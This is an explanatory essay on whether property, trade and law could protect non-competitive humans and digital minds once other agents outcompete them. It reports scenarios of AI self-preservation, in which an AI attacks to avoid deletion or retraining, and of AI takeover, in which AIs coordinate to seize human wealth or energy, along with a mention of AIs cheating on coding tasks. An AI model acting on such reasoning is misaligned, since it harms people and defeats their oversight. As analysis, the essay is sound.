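# Whether property rights and accumulated wealth can keep non-competitive beings alive without a singleton

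## What it means to be outcompeted, and what property could protect

Property can keep a being alive after its work has stopped paying for its upkeep. A retired teacher sells no labour, but she may live on a pension, rent from a flat or dividends from shares. Some philosophers and economists have asked whether property could support whole populations in this way, permanently, once other agents do every kind of work better and more cheaply. Those populations might include all biological humans, as well as digital minds, which are AI systems or emulations of human brains that run on computers and that anyone with the hardware can copy.

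A being is *non-competitive* if its work sells for less than the cost of keeping it alive, even if it is skilled and hardworking. If a woman needs 20,000 a year to live and a machine does her job for 3,000, no employer will pay her much more than 3,000. The other 17,000 must come from property or from transfers, meaning payments she receives without working in return. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applies this to a whole economy. In its scenario, cheap substitutes for human labour push wages down to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to subsist. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, approaches 100 percent, and humans who own capital become very wealthy. The notes reach this result by assuming strong protection of property rights, an assumption that is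 in dispute.

Horses were outcompeted in a similar way, and they owned nothing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* reports that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 but three million in 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over the hauling. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) says that at the margin the horse "was not worth its feed and care", and asks what would happen to people without property if the same became true of them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that humans, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Voting and revolt can also affect property, since voters decide how the state taxes it and a crowd can seize it.

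### Dying out and dwindling

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) challenges the belief that evolution, left alone, will keep producing better kinds of life. Bostrom describes two futures. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", human minds running on computers gain an advantage by handing one mental task after another to specialised modules, until perhaps nothing conscious remains. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may stay conscious, but competition favours those who do only drudgery, and humour, love, art and sport disappear. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling these futures out.

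The losers in both futures are what Bostrom calls *eudaemonic agents*, which keep consciousness and pursuits that they value for their own sake, even though this makes them somewhat less efficient. He compares some of them to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans. The winners are *fitness-maximizers*, which put all their resources into growing or copying themselves. A eudaemonic agent can be competitive for a long time. A digital mind that rests one day a week may still earn enough to cover its running costs, and it becomes non-competitive only when rivals that never rest have pushed the price of its work below those costs.

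Bostrom distinguishes two ways the eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. Their rivals may gradually obtain their resources until the eudaemonic agents have none left and become extinct, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. Bostrom questions whether they could avoid expropriation (the taking of property without full payment, by force or by law) in the long run. Even if they could, he argues, surviving with a dwindling share would be a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better purposes.

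Bostrom suggests in a footnote that strict enforcement of property rights might limit the destruction to resources that the eudaemonic agents did not originally own. He adds that these agents might also salvage something by settling new territory, although the more efficient fitness-maximizers would eventually get everywhere before them. Even perfect enforcement would therefore protect only existing holdings and leave unclaimed resources to whoever reaches them first.

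Extinction is a loss to the beings who die out, while the waste of unclaimed resources lowers the value of the future as a whole. A retiree who wants to know whether her pension will last has little reason to count that waste. Bostrom himself does not treat a falling share as bad in every case. Later in the paper, he says the goal is to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. He accepts that other agents, such as property-owning robots without feelings, could shrink the eudaemonic fraction and still do good on balance if they increased total resources.

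Transfers could also fill the gap between earnings and upkeep, but copying makes them hard to sustain. Bostrom thinks digital minds might double in number within days, and a welfare programme that promised each of them a minimum income while allowing unlimited reproduction would quickly go bankrupt, whatever the rate of economic growth. *Superintelligence 17* describes a way round this, in which new minds get their starting resources from their parents instead of a common pool. A mind that makes a million copies of itself then has to divide its own wealth among them, and other minds' wealth is unaffected.

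Bostrom's remedy is a *singleton*, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), its powers would include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would be a singleton, unless independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Other examples would be a superintelligent machine that stayed out of sight and enforced a few background rules, or a single moral code that agents found it in their interest to adopt and enforce. Under this broad definition, a body of law that all powerful agents obeyed and enforced on one another might also count, if it coordinated their conduct closely enough.

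### Survival, absolute wealth and relative wealth

Whether property protects its holder depends on what the holder wants from it. The holder may want *survival*, *absolute wealth* (what its property can buy) or *relative wealth* (its share of all the wealth there is). These can move in different directions. If a community of retirees owns 50 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and a century later owns 200 of 10,000, it can buy four times as much as before, assuming prices have not changed, but its share has fallen from a half to a fiftieth.

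*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a blog essay, forecasts that almost all humans might live in great abundance while their part of the economy shrinks towards zero. It treats human survival as a separate, open question that depends on how fiercely AI systems compete with one another and how far they want the same resources as humans. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes a passage describing a much poorer outcome, in which most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by medicine and machines that they generally cannot afford. (A rentier is a person who lives on income from property.) The notes consider this outcome possible but not especially likely, since people with some capital should do well unless others steal it or artfully manoeuvre it away from them. That judgement depends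 mostly on whether people can keep their capital.

An account balance can be a misleading measure of absolute wealth. Someone whose pension doubles while food and rent rise tenfold is poorer, so an asset's real return, its yearly gain after inflation, matters more than its advertised return. Average inflation can also mislead, because a biological human near subsistence depends on a few physical goods. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a human economy and an AI economy sharing a finite planet come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. If food became more expensive while software and entertainment became almost free, the average price level could fall and a person on a fixed income could still go hungry.

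A small saver today can live securely while owning a negligible share of the world's assets. But in some contests, such as land auctions, lobbying campaigns and arms races, the richer side wins, and an owner whose share of wealth keeps falling will lose more of them. How much a falling share endangers survival therefore depends on whether the law protects small owners as well as it protects large ones.

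Survival also has to be defined over a period of time. If a holder has a chance *p* each year of losing everything, its chance of still owning anything after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a retiree has a 97 percent chance of still owning something after 30 years. A digital mind that does not age has a 37 percent chance after 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance after 5,000. Arrangements that are safe enough for a human retirement would therefore almost certainly fail a mind that lives for thousands of years. A kind of being can also disappear while every member's property is secure, if its heirs come to prefer growth to leisure.

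### The parts of a property right

The legal theorist Honoré, quoted in *Ownership and Possession*, observed that everywhere an owner can, in the simple case, use a thing, stop others using it, lend it, sell it or leave it by will. His fuller list, as the Ames Foundation summarises it, contains the rights to possess, use and manage a thing, take its income, consume or destroy it and pass it on, together with immunity from expropriation. Theorists disagree about how firmly these rights belong together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "bundle theory", on which a person's property is whatever entitlements the law happens to grant, with the view that ownership has a settled content across many legal systems. The dispute matters to anyone who must live on property for a very long time, because if ownership is only a bundle, a legislature can remove one right after another without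 ever plainly taking the thing.

A being that lives on its assets needs title to them and the rights to use them, earn income from them and exclude others from them. It also needs an enforcer, because its immunity from expropriation is only as reliable as whoever upholds it.

Title is the recognised claim to be the owner, with the power to sell and bequeath. An owner loses it entirely when a registrar strikes out her name. It can also lose value through *dilution*, which happens when the issuer creates new claims on the same assets. If an investor owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the company gives its managers another 100 for nothing, her stake falls from a tenth to a twentieth. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a blog post, describes a seizure that might disrupt little, in which some shares and titles change hands in a government database while the same AI systems go on doing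 the same jobs. Whoever takes a workshop from the craftsman who runs it loses the craftsman's skill, but there is no such loss in taking assets from a passive investor, who lives on returns and does not manage them.

The right of use lets an owner employ a thing and decide how others may employ it. It fails when someone else has *effective control*, the power to decide in practice what the asset does, whoever holds the legal title. A person who lives in her own house has both title and control. Shareholders gave up most of their control long ago, and *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that the gap between title and control will widen when AI systems run companies faster than their human owners can follow.

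Income means rent, interest and dividends. Taxes can take it, managers can keep profits inside the firm, and inflation can erode the value of fixed payments, so an owner can keep full title to an asset that no longer provides enough to live on.

Theft defeats exclusion, the power to keep others out. Bostrom describes this happening through a big coup or a series of minor assaults, and expects the fitness-maximizers to steal more than they lose because they are more productive. A digital mind has more to lose than a landlord, because the computer it owns may also be its body.

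The enforcer, today a state with courts and police, upholds all the rest. Its failure is the most serious, because a working court can restore stolen goods or correct a forged title, but nothing can do so once the court is gone. The enforcer may fall to an outside power. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers the possibility that capable AI disregards human property rights, captures all physical capital and sets human incomes at will, potentially at zero. The paper's policy proposals all assume that this does not happen. Stronger agents may also capture the enforcer from within, as in Bostrom's example of fitness-maximizers who influence governments to pass laws that unfairly favour them. Or a state under pressure may turn on owners itself. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* predicts that a state at war for its existence will expropriate rich people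 who have no army and no economic use.

An enforcer may also lose interest. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, argues that governments respond to citizens because they need them, and that a state which draws most of its revenue from AI capital will have no more reason to look after its people than an oil state has. The comparison fits less closely than the paper suggests. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia, where the government spends a good deal of its oil money on salaries and subsidies for its citizens. A ruler who does not need his subjects' work may still pay them, but they have little power to insist on it.

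An owner can lose out without anyone violating any part of their property rights, because property law protects against taking but does not guarantee what the property will be worth. For example, a landowner can keep all their land, and every legal power over it, while factories make other people far richer.

The hopeful view is that secure property, investment income and stable law would let non-competitive beings survive alongside much more efficient competitors. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates it in *Prefer Law to Values* on Overcoming Bias by comparing humans among far more capable robots to a person choosing a country to retire to. The opposing view, whose main argument comes from Bostrom, is that theft, taxation, dilution, loss of control or the faster growth of others would erode these beings' holdings unless a singleton protected them.

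## Why stronger agents might respect the property of weaker ones

Hanson's comparison with a retiree is part of a longer argument about what humans should want from machines that surpass them. He wrote *Prefer Law to Values* in 2009, after asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

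Hanson compared choosing what kind of robots to live among with choosing a new country after having to leave your own. You would want friends nearby, cheap goods, employers who valued your skills and a government that kept predation in check. You would not choose a country because its people were sickly and made you feel superior, or because of how they answered surveys about values. A retiree would care less about employers but want the rest. Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because they will be trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees, with little to sell, and will mainly need the robots to respect their property.

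The argument that robots would respect human property assumes that they keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves. Robots that trade with one another need rules about theft and contract, so they have a reason to keep those rules working. They would have no such reason to maintain a separate code that protected only humans.

Comparing humans among far superior robots to retirees makes the humans look better off than they are in one respect. A retiree can choose her country and leave it, and a country that wants her savings has a reason to treat her well. The humans might have nowhere to go that the robots could not reach.

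### From retirees to brain emulations

Hanson restated the idea in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written about machines that design ever more intelligent successors. The reply repeats Hanson's April 2010 advice to make the line between "them" and "us" less salient and to share institutions for keeping the peace. It also proposes strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. Hanson argues that if courts enforce such contracts for long enough, later generations will hesitate to break them, for fear that contract practice in general would break down, and larger social orders with it. He admits that this might fail in some scenarios, but thinks it far easier than proving that AI systems, and every system they go on to build, will always have benign values.

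Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulations of human brains, or "ems", most of which think about a thousand times faster than a human. Humans start out rich as a group because they own everything from which this economy grows. In his abstract of the chapter on ordinary humans, Hanson says that people today do not kill retirees and take their belongings, partly because this would threaten the legal, financial and political order on which everyone relies, and partly because people have social ties to retirees. In a passage from the book that Econlib (2016) reprints, he says that ems may likewise hold back from killing humans and taking their property if they rely on the same systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and keep many direct ties to humans.

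Workers today also expect to grow old themselves, whereas no em expects to become a biological human. Hanson answers that ems retire too. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) explains that an em's mind grows inflexible after it has experienced perhaps a century or two of work, and that the em may then live on at leisure at a slower speed. Slow em retirees would be vulnerable to the same wars and revolutions as humans, so the two groups would be allies in keeping the em world stable. Anyone who wanted to rob the humans would have to rob the em retirees as well, or persuade the other ems that humans were a different case.

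Because ems run so fast, this restraint would also have to last through a great deal of history. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each em generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. His figure implies about 100 generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 30 years, there would be about 33 generations a year, and the yearly risk would be about 15 percent. Even then, the total risk would pass one half in the fifth year.

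Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two. He gave the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy the same estimate and said he did not know what would follow. His argument therefore covers only a small part of an ordinary human retirement.

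Chalmers, quoted in Hanson's *When Is “Soon”?*, objected that humans may have too little to offer far more powerful systems to make cooperation worth their while, and that those systems may have little incentive to respect human law. Hanson answered that earlier generations also differed enormously in power from their distant descendants, but managed their conflicts because overlapping generations had roughly comparable power. If growth merely speeds up, each generation can still bargain with the next. He conceded that familiar methods seem insufficient if a single machine unexpectedly takes over the world from a basement.

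The chain of neighbouring generations helps parents more than it helps someone who stays alive while a hundred generations pass. Hanson responded by imagining that a tiny fraction of people in every generation have their brains preserved in plastic and are revived over the next thousand generations. He doubted that this would suddenly make conflict between generations unmanageable. But people who wake up after a thousand generations own something only if every generation in between has kept promises to people it had never dealt with. They would have almost no bargaining power, so they would depend on others' fear that property rights would unravel.

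### What a robbery would cost the robbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong that fear has to be. Let a weak group own a fraction *s* of all wealth. Stronger agents can seize it once. Afterwards they lose a fraction *c* of all wealth every year, because they trust one another less, lend on worse terms and spend more on protection. If they discount the future at a rate *r*, a permanent yearly loss of *c* is equivalent to a loss of *c*/*r* today. Robbery pays when

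*s* > *c*/*r*.

If we ignore growth for now and assume a discount rate of 10 percent, robbing a group that holds 0.1 percent of all wealth breaks even when it adds a permanent cost of 0.01 percent of total wealth a year, since 0.01 divided by 0.10 is 0.1. At any higher cost, the robbers lose more than they gain.

The fear of setting a precedent for robbery protects small holders much better than large ones. Suppose that the world's wealth is about five times its yearly income, and that robbers discount future losses at 10 percent a year. A group that owns a thousandth of all wealth is then protected if the robbers expect the precedent to cost them a twentieth of one percent of the world's income each year, far less than rich countries now spend on police and courts. For a group that owns half of everything, they would have to expect to lose 5 percent of all wealth each year, or a quarter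 of all income, forever. This is a problem for Hanson's scenario, in which humans begin by owning nearly everything and are most worth robbing just as they stop being useful.

Growth helps the weak if the damage grows along with the economy. At a growth rate *g* below *r*, the cost in today's terms rises to *c*/(*r* − *g*). With growth of 5 percent a year, the group in the first example would be safe until it owned 0.2 percent.

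As a group's share of wealth shrinks, it can pay for fewer guards, lawyers and allies to defend itself. Suppose its resistance destroys a fifth of whatever robbers try to take. They would net 0.08 percent of all wealth from a group with 0.1 percent, and 0.008 percent from a group with 0.01 percent. Because this kind of resistance shrinks in proportion to the prize, it never makes robbing a small group unprofitable. A fixed cost of breaking the precedent of respecting property does make it unprofitable once the group is small enough. If that cost is still worth 0.1 percent of all wealth today, robbing the smaller group costs more than twelve times what it brings in.

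But the cost may be lower when the group is tiny, perhaps because hardly anyone notices the theft or those who notice do not feel threatened. If the yearly cost fell to 0.0001 percent of wealth, its present value would be only 0.001 percent, and the gain from robbing the smaller group would be eight times that. The precedent argument therefore works only if the other strong agents react to the breach itself, however small the victim.

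The formula also assumes that the strong act as one. A robber acting alone would keep all the loot and suffer only part of the damage. If it owned 1 percent of all wealth and bore 1 percent of the damage, it would gain from seizing anything worth more than 0.001 percent of all wealth, a hundredth of the earlier threshold. Fear of a general collapse of property rights will not stop this robber, so others have to deter it by punishing it or refusing to deal with it.

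### Robbing one group and keeping the law for the rest

Stronger groups have often kept property secure among themselves while taking it from others. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' account of *Raid or Trade?*, European settlers came to North America with royal charters granting them large tracts of land and found tribes who could credibly claim to control the same land. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) modelled the choice between fighting and bargaining that followed. According to The American Conservative, it concluded that the choice depended on the relative costs of the two. Better weapons on one side made violence more likely. Clear land rights that other tribes recognised made bargaining less costly and more common.

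The historical record broadly fits this. From 1790 to 1840, treaties with American Indians far outnumbered battles in each decade, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. Anderson and McChesney link the change to the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, anyone who wanted a tribe's land generally had to fight for it themselves or turn to the local militia. Afterwards the army did much of the fighting, and the settlers who gained the land no longer bore most of the burden. The timing alone cannot prove that the army caused the change, since the settler population and its weapons were growing too.

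Counting treaties also makes the early decades look more lawful than they were. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concluded from the treaties that the government used its superior military strength to lower the prices it paid for Indian land. A weak owner may receive a signed contract and a payment and still lose most of the land's value.

These seizures did not destroy property law among the settlers, who bought, sold and mortgaged the land in courts that upheld their titles. In the model's terms, *c* was close to zero. A white farmer in Ohio could see the government break a treaty with a tribe without concluding that it would take his own farm next. South African governments protected the property of white citizens for decades while taking property from black citizens. The line between the groups was so clear that the protected group had little to fear from the precedent.

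Hanson's advice to play down the division between humans and machines addresses this danger, as does his condition that both rely on closely connected institutions. Humans in an em economy would own shares in the same firms as the ems, perhaps through the same funds, whereas Native nations did not hold their land through the settlers' banks and stock exchanges. Seizing the humans' shares could frighten the other shareholders. But a shared registry that records which owners are biological humans would also make them easy to pick out. Personal ties may also help. Around the Bay of Fundy in what is now Canada, French colonists known as Acadians lived in unusual peace with their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century, until the British army and navy deported most of the Acadians in 1755.

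Stronger agents may be able to harm weaker ones while still meeting Hanson's condition that one law should cover both sides. A reader's comment under *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They subsidise everyone alive who needs oxygen, but anyone born later must pay the market price. The rule would apply equally to all new minds, but only the biological ones would suffer from it.

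### Property as an assumption

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in February 2026 to the way economists reason about a world with AI more capable than people. Most of their models simply assume that property rights are well defined and enforced. In practice, he argued, a property right often amounts to a row in a database that a state or corporation runs. The row has force because a state has a monopoly on violence, is able to monitor what people do, and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Totalitarian and colonial regimes show how ownership changes when power does. Anyone who assumes stable property is therefore making a claim about who will govern, and should defend it. (Kulveit also worries that capable AI could change what owners want, which raises a question of control more than of title.)

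Hanson defends such a claim, but mainly the part about willingness, arguing that strong agents have a reason to want the law upheld. Monitoring is harder for humans to count on. If a human court takes a month to hear a case about ems that think a thousand times faster than people, the ems experience more than 80 years in that time. Only a court that ran at em speed could keep up, so human owners would depend on judges from the stronger side.

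Kulveit also warns against long chains of assumptions. If a forecast depends on ten assumptions, any of which could reverse its result, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent, provided they are independent. Assumptions such as human survival, human ownership of capital and courts that enforce human claims would probably tend to hold or fail together, which makes the combination likelier than 0.6 percent but still less likely than any one of them alone.

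An argument from biology is that property does not always need a state. John Maynard Smith studied contests in which two animals want the same thing, worth *V*, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by *C*. "Hawks" always fight, "doves" never do, and a third type fights for what it already holds and gives way otherwise. Two animals of the third type never fight, and each receives *V*/2 on average if each is equally likely to be the holder. A hawk among them gets *V* without a fight in half of its encounters and has to fight, with even odds, in the other half. Its average is (3*V* − *C*)/4, which is less than *V*/2 whenever *C* is greater than *V*. In that case, respect for possession can sustain itself without police, and the sharp borders between wolf pack territories look like an example.

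By the same formula, the convention fails when a hawk can rob an owner at almost no risk, because *C* is then close to zero and the hawk gains by robbing. A very capable AI facing a human owner is in roughly this position. Those who use the biological argument to defend human property add that AIs would still need the convention among themselves, and that robbing humans might weaken it or lead other AIs to treat the robber as a legitimate target. This again depends on whether the other AIs care about a small victim.

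### The dispute over owning galaxies

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expects that once robots can replace all human labour, people who invest well will own an ever larger share of everything, and their heirs may eventually own galaxies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that this follows from their premises but thinks several of the unstated ones are absurd: that humans remain the main owners of capital, that humans can still invest sensibly when machines outthink them, and that the law respects private claims indefinitely and at unlimited scale. Trammell and Patel want heavy taxes on wealth, which Mowshowitz calls the "nice" way of not respecting private property.

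Mowshowitz expects human owners to lose whichever way the law treats AIs. If AIs may own property, they will earn the best returns and end up with the capital, even if no one steals from humans. If AIs may not own property, they will find it hard to do business, and the property system may stop working. If humans do not lose their wealth fast enough, he expects AIs to coordinate to take it while respecting one another's holdings. He says this has commonly happened to groups that lost their power but still held a large part of the wealth. Such a group is also the most tempting target in the model.

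Others attacked the idea of galaxy ownership more bluntly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared a human legal title to an index card written in crayon and waved at the sea. One critic pointed to the Aztecs, who lost their gold to a stronger army. The same critic granted that several AIs might well recognise property among themselves, as countries follow international law to avoid the losses of war, but saw no reason why humans would be included, just as people do not treat a dog's marks on trees as titles to land.

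The blogger Scott Alexander, whom this critic had listed as perhaps a believer, gave the fullest reply. He agreed that the survival of property rights is not obvious and defended it as one possibility among many. If AI turns out hostile to human interests, nobody gets anything. If its makers succeed in aligning it with some ideal of moral goodness, it may redistribute everything. Alexander thinks there is also a strong possibility that companies will keep training AI to follow written instructions to serve users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, much like those for a good remote worker. Anyone who wanted to change those instructions to stage a private coup would have to get past the safety staff, the shareholders and the government. People who are already rich would want the existing order to continue, and few others would have time to replace it, so money could keep its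 value through the transition.

Alexander's opponents doubted that AI systems follow their instructions as intended, since current ones still cheat at programming tasks. He replied that he was not claiming they fully do, only that if humans survive, it may be because this kind of training eventually worked. A harder objection to answer is that even if a chief executive cannot turn the AI against his own company, the company as a whole might turn it against everyone else, and the staff and shareholders who would block the chief executive's plan could profit from the company's.

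A third participant in the exchange put more than 90 percent probability on outcomes in which a superintelligent AI does not care about human property. In some of the remaining outcomes, a small group controls the AI, disagrees about what to do with it, and settles the dispute by dividing the universe among themselves. The group then builds the next generation of machines to respect the boundaries. The owners would have something like property because machines enforced it. Current shareholdings might guide the division if the group felt bound to its shareholders or needed an obvious rule for sharing, but people outside the group could not insist on this.

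In Alexander's version, more people share control because the coup needs help from many officials and business leaders, who may prefer to keep using money and shares. But in the scenario he cites, the richest tycoon always ranks below the few people who control the AIs.

Most of this dispute is about enormous claims, many of them to things nobody has reached yet. A retiree who needs food, shelter and medicine is asking for far less. Mowshowitz, who rejects the galaxy scenario, thinks that if humans somehow kept control of such an economy, a very small tax could support everyone alive in great comfort. He also says that once people have no leverage, whatever they receive is charity.

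## Giving AI systems property and contract rights of their own

Hanson hoped that humans and machines would live under one law, but the law now treats AI systems only as property. An AI system cannot enforce a contract or keep its earnings, and its owner may delete it. Some writers think this arrangement endangers humans and propose that capable AIs should own property too, so that a machine strong enough to rob people would have its own reasons to preserve the courts.

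The most detailed version of this proposal comes from the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Salib and Goldstein consider only how AIs would behave, leaving aside whether they are conscious. The proposal concerns AIs that have different goals from humans, can plan around what others will do, and have roughly as much power as humans.

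### Why both sides attack

If an AI's goals only partly match those of the company that owns it, the company gains by deleting or retraining it. Either would prevent the AI from getting what it wants, so the AI has a reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the company. Each side then has a reason to strike first and to make sure the other cannot recover. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who can each attack or ignore the other. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

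| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans and AIs ignore each other, each side pursues its own goals with its own resources and gets 3,000, the highest combined payoff. If the AIs attack humans who have left them alone, they take what the humans had, minus whatever the fighting destroys, and end with 5,000 while the humans get nothing. If the humans attack AIs that have left them alone, the payoffs are reversed. If both attack, the fighting destroys much more and either side may lose, so each can expect only 1,000.

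Humans who expect the AIs to ignore them can get 3,000 by doing the same or 5,000 by attacking. If they expect an attack, they get nothing by ignoring the AIs and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking gives them more in both cases, and the AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 they would have had in peace. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that ranking the outcomes differently would produce a different game.

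A promise of peace does not change either side's payoffs. If the AIs broke the promise and won, humans would have no court in which to sue them, nor would the AIs if humans did the same.

A law against deleting AIs would change the payoffs, but perhaps not enough. If it guaranteed 1,500 to AIs that obey humans who exploit them, and left the humans 3,500, the AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and the humans would rather exploit them than leave them alone for 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work, because the humans would have to give up at least 1,000 and still keep at least 3,000. The AIs might also expect humans to repeal a protection that costs humans money.

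### What trade adds

Courts cannot enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, but they can enforce a sale. Humans might give an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine design. Without a court, a small deal like this is also a prisoner's dilemma, since whoever receives the other's half first does best by keeping it and giving nothing back. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs, with the buyer's first:

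| | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With a court, the cheated party can sue and recover its loss. The cheat ends up with 2, less than the 3 it would have earned honestly, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

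A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001. The large game then becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

If each side expects the other to trade, neither gains by attacking. But mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early, while AIs are still weak, because making that sacrifice would signal that humans intend to trade.

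The figure of 1,667 deals understates how hard peace would be to reach. In the model, a player who attacks late ends with 5,000 in total, as if its earlier profits had vanished. A real AI could keep those profits and attack anyway, so only future trade can restrain it. Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting. They say it would generally just raise the number of deals needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal is worth a fixed percentage less to a player than the one before it, even an endless series of deals adds up to a finite sum, which exceeds 5,000 only if that percentage is below 0.06 percent.

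Suppose an AI gains *b* a year from trading with humans and discounts the future at a rate *r*. Future trade is then worth *b*/*r* to it, and it prefers peace if that is more than it could win by attacking. A yearly chance *h* that human work will become permanently worthless has the same effect as extra discounting, so the value of future trade falls to about *b*/(*r* + *h*). If *b* is 1 and *r* is 5 percent, future trade is worth 20, but if *h* is 15 percent, it is worth only 5.

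There is some evidence that commerce encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The parties in both cases were humans of broadly similar abilities. The Israeli experiment is especially relevant to people who live off property, since the participants owned shares and sold no labour.

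In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked why AIs would need legal rights when reputation alone makes most small trades work. Salib replied that reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that a company like Apple could not function if anyone with its passwords could lawfully empty its accounts. He also agreed with Filan that the dilemma arises only when neither side can be sure of an easy victory.

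### When humans have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein write that private law rights "will generate no human safety" if humans have nothing to offer. But they think human work could keep its value for a long time because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

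An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips. Any chip it uses to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes, so it pays people to look after its servers, even though it could do the job better. This could continue however capable the AI became. But if the AI is short of energy, which humans also need, its best course is to seize the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark".

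Comparative advantage ensures that the AI would hire people at some wage, but it will pay them no more than the chip time they save is worth, which may be too little to live on. Salib and Goldstein expect chip time to be so valuable that people could earn a great deal. But high prices also encourage AIs and companies to build more chips, which would lower both the price of chip time and human wages. Textbook trade theory usually treats each country's workforce as fixed, but factories could produce the hardware for new AI workers much as they produce other goods.

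Non-competitive beings would be the first to lose this protection. A retiree may still own land that an AI wants to use. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might trade with humans for resources alone, but say this would give the AIs a reason for peace only until the resources changed hands. Renting out the land would keep the trade going longer, but it would not deter an attack the way selling labour does, because an AI that killed the owner could keep using the land without paying rent, whereas killing its repair workers would end their work.

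Salib and Goldstein suggest a deterrent that does not depend on human labour. Humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over, which would hurt the AIs far more than the humans. Such a system could protect people who do no work, as long as the AIs could not disable it before they attacked.

### An AI with something to lose

Guive Assadi makes a similar proposal in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), without assuming that AIs will want to buy human labour. Like Hanson, he relies on the fear of precedent, but he wants to make sure that the strongest agents own property themselves, so that they have something to lose if robbery becomes normal.

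Assadi puts Alaska's private and state wealth at about a trillion dollars and asks why the other 49 states do not take it, since they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that such a seizure would destroy trust in property across the country. He also points to Russia's economic collapse between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants.

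The AIs would not need to care about humans for this to work. Assadi's example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It might like to turn the whole world into paperclips, but a revolution could fail. It could instead work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and it would choose whichever option it expected to yield more paperclips. Property would not restrain an AI that wanted to hurt people.

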